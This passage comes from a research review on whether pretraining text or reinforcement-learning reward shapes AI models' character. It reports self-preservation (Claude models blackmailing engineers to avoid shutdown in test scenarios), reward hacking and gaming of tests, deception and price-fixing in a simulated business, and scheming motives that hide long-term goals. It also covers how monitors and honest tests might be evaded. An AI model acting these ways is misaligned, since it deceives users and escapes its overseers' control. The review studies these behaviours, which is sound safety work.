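Observing models in ordinary use avoids some of these difficulties but is a poor way to catch rare behavior. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool and 0.03% of responses in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, far below the rates in its test scenarios. The figures come from different models and count different units. Ordinary requests also seldom give a model a reason to deceive anyone, so a low rate in everyday use does not rule out a much higher one in the few situations where the model's character matters most.

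## Which leaves the deeper mark on character: pretraining data or reward

Text and reward can each change a model's character considerably, but no published experiment shows which matters more in a frontier model. When two behaviors fit the later training equally well, the documents a model was trained on earlier often determine which one it adopts. Later examples or rewards that clearly favor one behavior usually override the influence of those documents, sometimes with very little data. Most of this evidence comes from small models, short runs or supervised fine-tuning.

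### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers should measure the effect of pretraining data by changing that data and keeping all later training the same. For the effect of reward, they should start every run from the same model and change only what the grader rewards.

Even two good experiments of this kind can leave the main question open. Suppose a model trained on ordinary text and sound tests sabotages its overseers in 1% of trials. In one experiment, documents about well-behaved AIs cut the odds of sabotage by a factor of eight, and in another, tests with loopholes multiply the odds by 50.

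| | Sound tests | Tests with loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1% | 34% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 0.13% | unknown |

If the two effects multiply, as in the formula for reward with a KL penalty, the missing figure for a model with both changes is about 6%, and the documents still help a lot. If reward erases the documents' effect, the figure is 34%. The two experiments can't distinguish these cases because neither trains a model with both changes. A crossed design would test all four combinations.

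The result also depends on the size of each change. Training on billions of tokens of new documents would probably change a model's character more than ten training steps with a new reward, but that comparison wouldn't reveal much about how labs train models. A mark can also be deep in two ways, which need separate tests: it can last through further training, or it can show up in situations far from the training data.

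### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens, and only the material about AI differed. Two of the models also trained on about 1% extra synthetic documents in which AIs behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, a model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers had generated documents about similar scenarios for 2,671 of the questions but not for the other 1,503. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

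| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behavior helped just as much on questions they didn't match, so the model had learned more than a set of answers. The 45% baseline is harder to interpret because random choice would give 50%, so it may partly reflect a small model with no clear preference.

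All four models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO, but no outcome-based reinforcement learning. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with the good documents 9%. Post-training narrowed the gap but left most of it, as the odds of a misaligned choice were about 8 times higher with ordinary text before post-training and about 5 times higher after it.

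Compared with ordinary text, the documents about bad behavior made the model more misaligned before post-training but less misaligned after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. Because the effect reversed, measuring a base model can be misleading about whether the documents will make the finished model more or less misaligned.

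The good documents also worked when added late. Post-trained models that saw them only in a final stage, about 1% of training, did just 2 points worse than models that saw about ten times as many throughout pretraining. But the documents didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning on bad examples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) adds the stage that Tice and colleagues left out, capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. Before that stage, OpenAI trained a pretrained model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini on documents about misaligned AIs. The documents made the model behave worse in settings close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. They did not affect results on more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior. This is the most direct evidence that heavy reinforcement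 learning can erase a prior, though some differences may have survived, since OpenAI reports only a tendency.

### Stories, reasons and practice on the test

Anthropic has tried similar methods on Claude. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat. They argue that when an agent task is unlike that chat data, the model falls back on its pretraining prior and treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI was not named Claude.

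If the fallback comes from the text a model was trained on, training on different text should change it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about admirable AIs, then fine-tuned it on generic chats. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents and stories. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations.

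Another set of experiments compared kinds of fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4. The test averaged results across three temptations: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions and reasons | 30 million | 3% |
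| The same kind of data with reasons, in larger quantity | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, the assistant resists the same kinds of temptation. To get responses that included reasons, the researchers told the model to think about ethics and openness as it wrote them, then removed that instruction before training. Responses that demonstrated the right action had little effect unless they also explained the reasons for it.

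Training on advice to users worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times the size, even though the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma in those conversations. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit, while training on cases like the test didn't improve audit results. The quality of the advice was essential. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data.

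Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which description of intended behavior their earlier training documents discussed.

Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their gains survive reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution, and trained them all in environments that reward harmless behavior. The three versions stayed ahead of the fourth. But this was a mild test, because the reward encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents. The experiment is also weak evidence for the researchers' view that capability training didn't cause the blackmail, because it left out the capability environments.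 They don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to reward-hack in environments that encourage it.

### Changing only the reward

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, ran the complementary experiment at OpenAI. They started two reinforcement-learning runs from the same model, with equal compute. One run used only the company's standard training data. The other replaced 5% of that data with synthetic conversations designed to test 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 fields. For example, a user might be planning a risky firmware update, and a good response would propose doing it in stages. The reward depended on criteria specific to each trait.

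The trait-trained model had an average trait score of 0.61 on new conversations, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. It also did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking, with an average gain of 9.1 points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave worse in other areas. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

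The new conversations alone might have caused the gains. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. Both runs used the same starting model and prompts, so only the reward could explain the difference.

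The trait-trained model also refused in 24% of responses on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13% for the baseline. The extra refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. But the average gain was only 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used real usage data, which suggests that the headline figure overstates the change in everyday behavior.

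These rubric rewards targeted character directly. The experiment shows that a small share of such reward can change a model's dispositions during an otherwise normal run, but not that a pass-or-fail reward for code would do so. Its 9 points can't be compared with the 25-point gap in *Alignment Pretraining* because the models, tests and amounts of data all differ. Jagadeesh and colleagues used no preparatory synthetic documents, so their result doesn't show how the same reward would affect a model with a different prior.

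### Do models drift back toward pretraining?

If pretraining leaves the deeper mark, further training might bring back pretrained behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) called this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety declined faster before leveling off. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

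Their theory treats a language model as a compressed version of all its training data. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \approx |D_{\text{alignment}}|\;\Delta_{\text{alignment}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much further the model has moved from it, measured by KL divergence. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

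The experiment doesn't clearly show a return to pretraining, though. Unsafe examples would make a model less safe whatever its pretraining was like, and a safer model has more safety to lose. The theory also pools all the data, so it doesn't account for the order of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a tenth as many documents worked nearly as well when they came last. A follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), links the reversion to fine-tuning examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the target.

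OpenAI's results are evidence against elasticity, which predicts that a more thoroughly aligned model will deteriorate faster. Jagadeesh and colleagues took their trait-trained model and a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned both on bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.08 and the other model's by 0.36.

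Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the trait rewards. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training entrench a persona more deeply than others. If ordinary outcome rewards also entrench a persona deeply, they could make a model's character, good or bad, harder to change later.

The fallback that Kutasov and colleagues describe differs in that it involves no further training. A model behaves well in situations that resemble its safety training and more like its pretraining text elsewhere. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey (2026) likewise judges that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a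 researcher's overall judgment, not a measured rate. It is hard to reconcile with the broad transfer OpenAI reports, but it is consistent with Anthropic's experience of training on cases like the test.

### Experiments that vary both

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a crossed design. The researchers invented a world where a model assigns shipping runs to crews, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. Mid-training documents described dispatchers who worked one of these ways. The models then learned from 8,192 example assignments, and the researchers varied how many distinguished the two motives. In ambiguous examples, the charter and the price favored the same crew.

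The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of mid-training.

| Documents describe | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that fit the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Following the charter | all ambiguous | 90% |
| Following the charter | 2% favor profit | 13% |
| Seeking profit | all ambiguous | 92% |
| Seeking profit | 2% favor the charter | 46% |

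In training, 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. Bayes' rule helps explain why. An ambiguous example is equally likely under either motive, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose the documents make the charter motive nine times as likely as the profit motive, and each motive leads to its own choice 95% of the time. A single profit-seeking example divides the odds by 19, lowering the probability of the charter motive from 90% to 32%, and a second lowers it to about 2%. The real network needed far more examples than that, but the amount of text was a poor guide to how hard its motive was to change.

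The change did not show in conversation. The model whose choices now mostly favored profit could still recall the charter, and its answers endorsed the charter about as often as those of the model that followed the charter. Asking a model about its values may therefore reveal what text it was trained on, but not how later training changed its choices.

Baines and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuning with GRPO, using a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B. With ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points under supervised fine-tuning but only 8 points under reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Both motives led to the rewarded answer, so the formula for reward with a KL penalty predicts that the documents' influence would last. One possible reason it didn't is that applying the charter takes several steps, while finding the cheapest crew is easy, so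 attempts to follow the charter may have failed more often. When the model reasoned in writing, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested combinations of document training and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They first trained some copies of the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They then ran GRPO on coding problems whose tests were either exploitable or sound. They hoped the documents would work like inoculation prompting without changing the training prompts.

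The documents made the model describe reward hacking more favorably, even under adversarial questioning. Yet the copies that learned to hack still became broadly misaligned, as in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, and more so with the documents. On a combined measure of misalignment, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36. The experiment was small, but neither simple guess would have predicted this result, and experiments that vary one factor at a time don't test this combination. An ordinary inoculation prompt prevented the broad misalignment, unlike in the Olmo 7B runs by Golechha and colleagues.

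In another case, documents could steer the effect of reward. Models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions adopted those positions when they later learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

Baines and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for only 24 steps, and most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's repeat of *Alignment Pretraining* used much heavier reinforcement learning but varied only the documents. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that crosses both factors at frontier scale with heavy outcome rewards. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists a related limitation, which is that the company did not test whether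 its alignment gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Such an experiment wouldn't require new pretraining, because documents still affect a model when they are added late in training. A lab could give two copies of one base model different documents, then train one version of each copy with sound graders and another with exploitable ones, testing all four at intervals. The reinforcement learning would use the most compute. Four runs the size of Beam's would take about 28 million GPU-hours, and four runs a tenth as long would take about 2.8 million. The lab would probably need to repeat each run, since runs under identical conditions in *Shallow Beliefs* produced quite different amounts of misalignment.

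## Rival accounts of what heavy reinforcement learning selects

The argument that training for results produces dangerous AI rests on four premises. Proponents of the leading accounts of what reinforcement learning does to a language model reject different ones. Some researchers expect a model's goals to keep coming from characters it learned in text. Others expect training to select whichever motives earn the most reward, or to produce goal pursuit that depends little on what the model learned from text. No experiment has yet shown which account is right, partly because very different motives can produce the same behavior during training.

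### The argument, premise by premise

1. Developers reward models for results.
2. With enough training, this selection outweighs the pretraining prior.
3. It selects a general tendency to steer toward outcomes, because that tendency helps with almost any task.
4. A capable system that steers toward outcomes is dangerous, whatever is going on inside it.

Few people dispute that developers reward models for results, although developers now also use rubrics and preference models to reward the way a model responds. It is less clear whether this selection outweighs what models learned in pretraining. In one experiment described earlier, 164 fine-tuning examples overrode the effect of 190 million tokens of documents, but in another, most of the effect of pretraining text survived later training.

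"Steering toward outcomes" covers very different systems. It includes a model that tries every trick to pass the tests in front of it but may have no further aims once the task is over. It also includes a model that pursues something years away, and so has a reason to gather power, avoid shutdown and hide its aims until it can act on them. The danger premise is much more plausible for long-term goals than for goals that end with the task, so evidence that training makes models try hard to succeed at tasks supports only part of the argument.

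Success in training doesn't reveal which outcomes a model will pursue later. Predicting them requires some idea of what produced that success, so the phrase "whatever is going on inside it" shouldn't be taken to mean that a model's internals are irrelevant. They do matter less once the harm is known. If a system reliably finds ways to bring about some outcome at people's expense, it makes little difference to those people whether a simulated tycoon or an alien planner chose the actions.

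Someone who is certain of the first premise, and gives each of the other three an 80% chance if the ones before it hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 51%. AI could still be dangerous if the argument failed, for instance because a model plays a dangerous character.

### Characters from text as the source of goals

According to the persona selection model, reward has not so far outweighed the pretraining prior in the way that matters for risk. In Marks and colleagues' account, post-training refines a language model's picture of the Assistant, one of the characters it learned to simulate, and the Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves.

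Under the persona account, a model may pursue goals, but how far it will go to achieve them depends on the character it is simulating. Marks and colleagues define agency as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the future one prefers. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximize profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. This behavior is compatible with the persona account because a ruthless businessperson is a familiar character.

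Some odd behavior is hard to explain unless models draw on characters from pretraining text. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Reward is very unlikely to have taught it that. Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. These cases show that models fill in details from pretraining text, but not that all of the models' goals come from it.

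One reason Marks and colleagues expect personas to supply most of a model's agency is that post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new. A base model can already write good code, but it often writes mediocre code because its training text contains so much of it. Post-training draws out the better code. The less post-training adds, the more of the final system, including its personas, comes from the base model. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

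The other argument is that training can more easily reuse abilities the base model already has than create new ones. A base model can already simulate people pursuing many kinds of goals in many circumstances, so training only has to set the goals. Developers also mostly reward behavior that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes.

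They concede that scaling up post-training may weaken the claim that it adds little new, and that it will create opportunities for agency that doesn't come from any persona. This concession already matters because reinforcement learning has since used more chip time than pretraining in at least one large model, Beam. The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds few abilities also comes from short runs on fairly small models.

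The reuse argument holds up better. Even Microsoft's long coding rollouts involve nothing that a patient software engineer wouldn't do. The argument would weaken if training moved to tasks unlike anything a person does. Marks and colleagues give the examples of reading industrial sensors or running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. Their impression, based on experience rather than measurement, is that the persona account predicted behavior no worse at the end of 2025 than at the start, although post-training grew substantially that year. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short statement of the idea, also expresses uncertainty about whether the account will remain a good description of AI assistants.

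### Operating systems, routers and shoggoths

How much safety follows from a good character depends on whether anything besides the character has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this question.

The operating-system view, at one end of the range, holds that the language model is a neutral simulator and that only the characters it simulates have agency. Post-training may rewrite the simulated Assistant and add simple features such as a content filter, but on this view it doesn't give the simulator aims. If this is right, making an AI assistant safe only requires giving the Assistant character good intentions.

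The shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, is at the other end of the range. On this view, the language model has goals of its own, possibly very strange ones, and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. The Assistant's kindness is then poor evidence about what the system will do in an extreme situation, because the model could stop playing the Assistant.

The router view lies between them. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch characters until it finds one that holds a user's attention. The whole system could then pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

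Another of their examples shows how a router could deceive people. In it, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system misleads its users even though none of its characters is lying, so checking the characters' honesty would not reveal the deception.

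Marks and colleagues expect a router to be far less dangerous than a shoggoth, because the router would be simple compared with the characters it chooses among, its effective goal would be easy to guess from the training, and whatever it chose would still behave like a character. They also consider that the model might simulate a whole story in which the assistant starts out helpful, with no bad intentions to find, and is corrupted later, like the hero of *Breaking Bad*.

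### The coin-flip test

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues tested for preferences when the Assistant isn't speaking. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks to give the model. If the coin lands heads, the task is to calculate the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, a kind of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes. If it lands tails, the task is to write a program to poison a city's water supply, which the model strongly dislikes. The message stops just before the user announces the result, and the model has to continue the user's words.

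Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then made 50 versions by pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and assigning each pair to heads and tails both ways. The model still gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

The base model's result rules out the simplest explanation, that text in general favors pleasant outcomes in such stories. Post-training must have changed how the model predicts a user's words, even though developers train it to produce the Assistant's words. This counts against a strict operating-system view, in which the trained model is still a pure predictor and only how it represents the Assistant has changed.

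The test doesn't show whose preference this is, because the results fit three explanations. The shoggoth view is that the language model itself has taken on the Assistant's likes and dislikes. The model may instead have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. A looser operating-system view is that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes.

The result also does not show that the model was trying to achieve anything. A biased guess about an imaginary coin changes nothing, whereas the risk argument concerns actions that bring about outcomes. Nor does the comparison show which part of post-training caused the bias. Repeating the test on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would help identify it.

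Other observations outside the chat format are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the beginning of a numbered recipe for making anthrax, without user or assistant turns. But when Claude Opus 4.6 received a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the words as part of a programming notebook and continued the file, as a base model might. A shoggoth with strong goals of its own would probably behave more consistently. Marks and colleagues think these observations do little to settle the matter.

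The persona account is easy to protect from contrary evidence. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then yes in the same answer, which hardly any human character would do. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to a simulator's failed attempt to portray a character. That explanation is reasonable for blunders but not for skilled behavior. If a model competently pursued the same unusual goal while playing several different characters, none of whom would have that goal, that would be strong evidence against the persona account.

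### Motives weighted by how well they earn selection

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, begin with the training process. They accept that selection can outweigh much of what a model learned from text, but leave open whether it gives the model a general tendency to steer toward outcomes.

The basic unit in this account is a cognitive pattern, meaning any computation in the network that influences its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens a pattern if it leads to actions that earn reward. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some result. This definition only describes which actions follow from which inputs, so the network doesn't need a part that looks like a desire. A persona could therefore have any of the motives discussed in this account.

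A coding agent might be rewarded for passing tests and for scoring well with a reward model. If some of the tests are wrong, a model that aims only to write correct code earns less reward than one that also passes the wrong tests and tailors its output to the reward model. Several quite different motives produce the highest-scoring behavior, and the motive the developers intended usually isn't among them.

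| Motive | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward on the current task | takes any action that scores well, on familiar and new tasks | developers can expose it with a suitable test |
| Scheming, or earning reward now to gain influence for a long-term goal | scores equally well, and a very wide range of long-term goals would lead to it | needs extra reasoning, and may misjudge when it is safe to act |
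| A patchwork of habits and narrow aims | fast, and can score equally well on familiar tasks | does worse on new kinds of task |
| Doing what the developers intend | prominent in the model's text and instructions | loses reward wherever the grader is flawed |

Mallen and Shlegeris compare the result of training to Bayesian inference. How likely a model is to end up with a motive depends on both how plausible that motive was initially and how strongly training selects for it, so the model may not end up with the motive that scores best. They point out that current models probably finish training without using some exploits that would have increased their reward, because the models never tried them.

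A calculation with the earlier formula for reward with a KL penalty shows how the two factors combine. Suppose that a model starts with a 99% chance of acting on its developers' intentions and a 1% chance of seeking reward, and that the same motive has to govern all its work. Both motives earn full reward on sound tasks. On the 5% of tasks with flawed graders, only the reward-seeker earns anything, so its average advantage is 0.05. Its odds grow by a factor of

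$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.05}{\beta}\right)$$

With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.65, and the chance of reward-seeking rises only to 1.6%. With β = 0.01, the factor is 148, and the chance rises to 60%. If developers repaired most of the graders, so that only 0.1% of tasks were flawed, the chance would be 1.1% even with the weaker penalty of β = 0.01. How strongly training favors a bad motive can therefore depend as much on task quality as on the amount of optimization.

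A competent schemer would earn the same reward as a reward-seeker, and the formula would multiply the odds of both by the same factor, so reward alone can't determine which of the two a model becomes.

Developers can test for reward-seeking by credibly offering a model high reward for doing something harmful, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. A reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while a schemer that cares about its later influence declines. Such tests make pure reward-seekers less likely to reach users, but they may also favor schemers that are good enough to pass.

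*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (Mallen, 2026) argues that this difference matters for interpreting reward hacking. A model that hacks because it seeks reward in general could find new ways to get it as its abilities grow, while one that hacks out of a collection of narrow habits is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from anything in its training. Two models that behave identically in training can therefore carry very different risks, which is a problem for the premise that steering is dangerous regardless of what is inside the model. *From personas to intentions* similarly argues that most methods for studying personas describe behavior in familiar situations and can't separate rival explanations of it.

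Mallen also admits that the account leaves out a model's reflection on its own aims, which might be the main influence on them, and ideas that spread between copies of a model through shared memory. Another weakness is that it mostly ignores the order of events. If developers catch and penalize an exploit a few times early on, the model may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. If a few such early accidents led two long runs with the same starting model, tasks and graders to produce different motives, the behavioral account would be of little use for prediction, because it derives motives from the behavior that gets selected over the whole of training.

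### Different characters for different tasks

The calculation above assumed that one motive governs everything a model does. If it can act on different motives in different settings, the formula applies to each setting separately. With β = 0.1, the chance of reward-seeking starts at 1% and rises to 99.6% on the tasks with flawed graders, but stays at 1% everywhere else. A penalty strong enough to keep a general bad motive rare may therefore do nothing to prevent one limited to certain settings.

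Betley, who led the original insecure-code experiments, thinks something like this happens in real models. According to *RL creates split personas* (Betley, 2026), each rewarded hack makes hacking slightly more acceptable to the model in general and considerably more acceptable in similar situations. Training on other tasks cancels most of the general effect, but parts of the local effect remain. Over a long training run, the model learns to adopt whatever character tends to earn reward in each situation, along with convenient beliefs, such as that its surroundings are simulated.

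On this account, reinforcement learning can outweigh what a model learned in pretraining without making the model steer toward outcomes in general. The model steers where training rewarded it, most likely in hard technical tasks, and could still pass every character test that resembles an ordinary conversation. Betley suspects that no amount of alignment training will make a model reliably safe while other training environments reward misbehavior. Betley presented no new experiments with this framing and describes it as far from proven.

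An Anthropic experiment gives this account some support. The company trained an early reinforcement-learning snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted in the discussion of *RL creates split personas*, the model took actions it believed would earn a high reward on the current task, even when they were harmful or deceptive. But it appeared aligned when nothing suggested reward or grading. It showed no sign of the broad hostility seen after training on insecure code, or of seeking reward or influence beyond the current task. When it monitored copies of itself for reward hacking, it didn't cover for them.

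This is some of the best evidence on what outcome rewards select, because the hacks were real and the model was large. It supports the claim that reward can override a well-behaved character, at least in some settings. It also suggests that training need not produce a long-term goal, which the strongest version of the risk argument requires. However, the researchers chose the training tasks because they could be hacked, so an ordinary run with occasional flaws may produce much weaker reward-seeking. The persona account doesn't clearly predict the outcome either, since rewarding so much cheating might be expected to make the Assistant a generally dishonest character.

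Anthropic reported that its newest model, unlike Mythos 5, stopped during the cybersecurity incidents once it realized that the system was real. Betley guesses that the newest model stopped because it had gone through less reinforcement learning, and that more of it in exploitable environments would teach the model to deceive itself as Mythos 5 did. If such training did not impair the model's judgment of what was real, that would count against the split-persona account.

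### Goal pursuit built by reward alone

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without text. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without training on any human games. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, its agency can't have come from a persona, because it never learned one.

AlphaZero is weaker evidence about language models. It had no simulated agents to reuse, so training had to build something new, whereas a language model already solves some tasks by acting like a competent person, and reward can strengthen that behavior. AlphaZero also played a huge number of games, each with an unambiguous result, and it never pursued winning outside the game. It shows that reward can build goal pursuit from scratch, but not how much reward that would take in a model that already has simulated agents to reuse.

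Byrnes (2026) makes the most forceful case for danger in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. An AI could never found and run companies for years, or invent new sciences, by acting at random, so its success at such things would need an explanation. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. The AI might imitate people who can do these things, or it might search for actions that bring about the future it prefers, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.

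An AI that imitates people is about as considerate as they are, but one that chooses actions by their consequences tends to pursue even innocent aims ruthlessly. If it cares whether people are happy, it may find that drugging them works best. If it has a rule against lying, it can end up lying whenever it expects not to be caught.

Byrnes does not think that today's language models are like this. He attributes their abilities almost entirely to imitation, which implies that selection has not outweighed the prior so far. He expects the danger to come later, when developers try to go far beyond what people have already written. He argues that they will then have to either add the full power of consequentialism to language models or replace them with something that has it.

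Byrnes supports this step with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. The question is whether they would develop new sciences and industries, as humanity did. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, so Byrnes argues that they would have to select ideas by whether they work. Over the centuries, this selection would increasingly replace the influence of the pretraining text.

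One reader objected that humans pass this test without being ruthless, because they also have social instincts, and that a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as it became more consequentialist. Byrnes agrees that evolution made people considerate but thinks nobody yet knows how to do the same for AI. The main question is therefore whether attitudes learned by imitation can survive prolonged selection for results. The trait rewards of Jagadeesh and colleagues show that reinforcement learning doesn't always push toward ruthlessness, but Byrnes would expect a sufficiently capable model to learn to satisfy such graders without having the traits.

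Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expects a more gradual change. In the scenario, developers first train a helpful, honest assistant, and long training on agent tasks then distorts it. Its concept of honesty shifts to permit convenient exceptions. It also comes to pursue intermediate goals, such as gathering information or resources, for their own sake, because working out their purpose each time takes effort that training doesn't reward. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists reward itself and such intermediate goals among the things a model might end up pursuing.

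Kokotajlo imagines the Assistant itself changing until it no longer resembles any character in the pretraining text, rather than a hidden shoggoth replacing it. On this view, the persona account describes where training starts but doesn't limit where it can end. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion even assuming the persona account is roughly true. No superintelligent AI appears in a base model's training data, so a model that becomes one has to extrapolate how its character would behave, and people may not approve of the result.

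These writers expect somewhat different warning signs. If Byrnes is right, a model's rules should increasingly become rules about getting caught, so that it behaves well mainly where someone might check. If Kokotajlo is right, words such as "honest" may slowly come to mean less in the model's own reasoning. An April 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong proposes a third sign, written reasoning that people can no longer follow, because reasoning should stay human-like if training selects among human-like characters.

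Unreadable reasoning would be ambiguous evidence, though. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning without any known change in its aims. Marks and colleagues also aren't sure that the persona account predicts readable reasoning, because a language model may treat its reasoning either as the Assistant's thoughts or as scratch work that doesn't belong to the Assistant.

The experiment outlined earlier, which gives copies of one model different documents before heavy outcome training, would be a better test. If the copies still differed afterward in how they treated people, including when nobody seemed to be checking, that would greatly weaken the view that enough reward training creates its own goals.

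### Does training for reward produce a model that seeks reward?

Many early arguments about AI risk assumed that a system trained to maximize reward would have reward as its goal. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that this doesn't follow, because a system's goal need not be what its training selects for.

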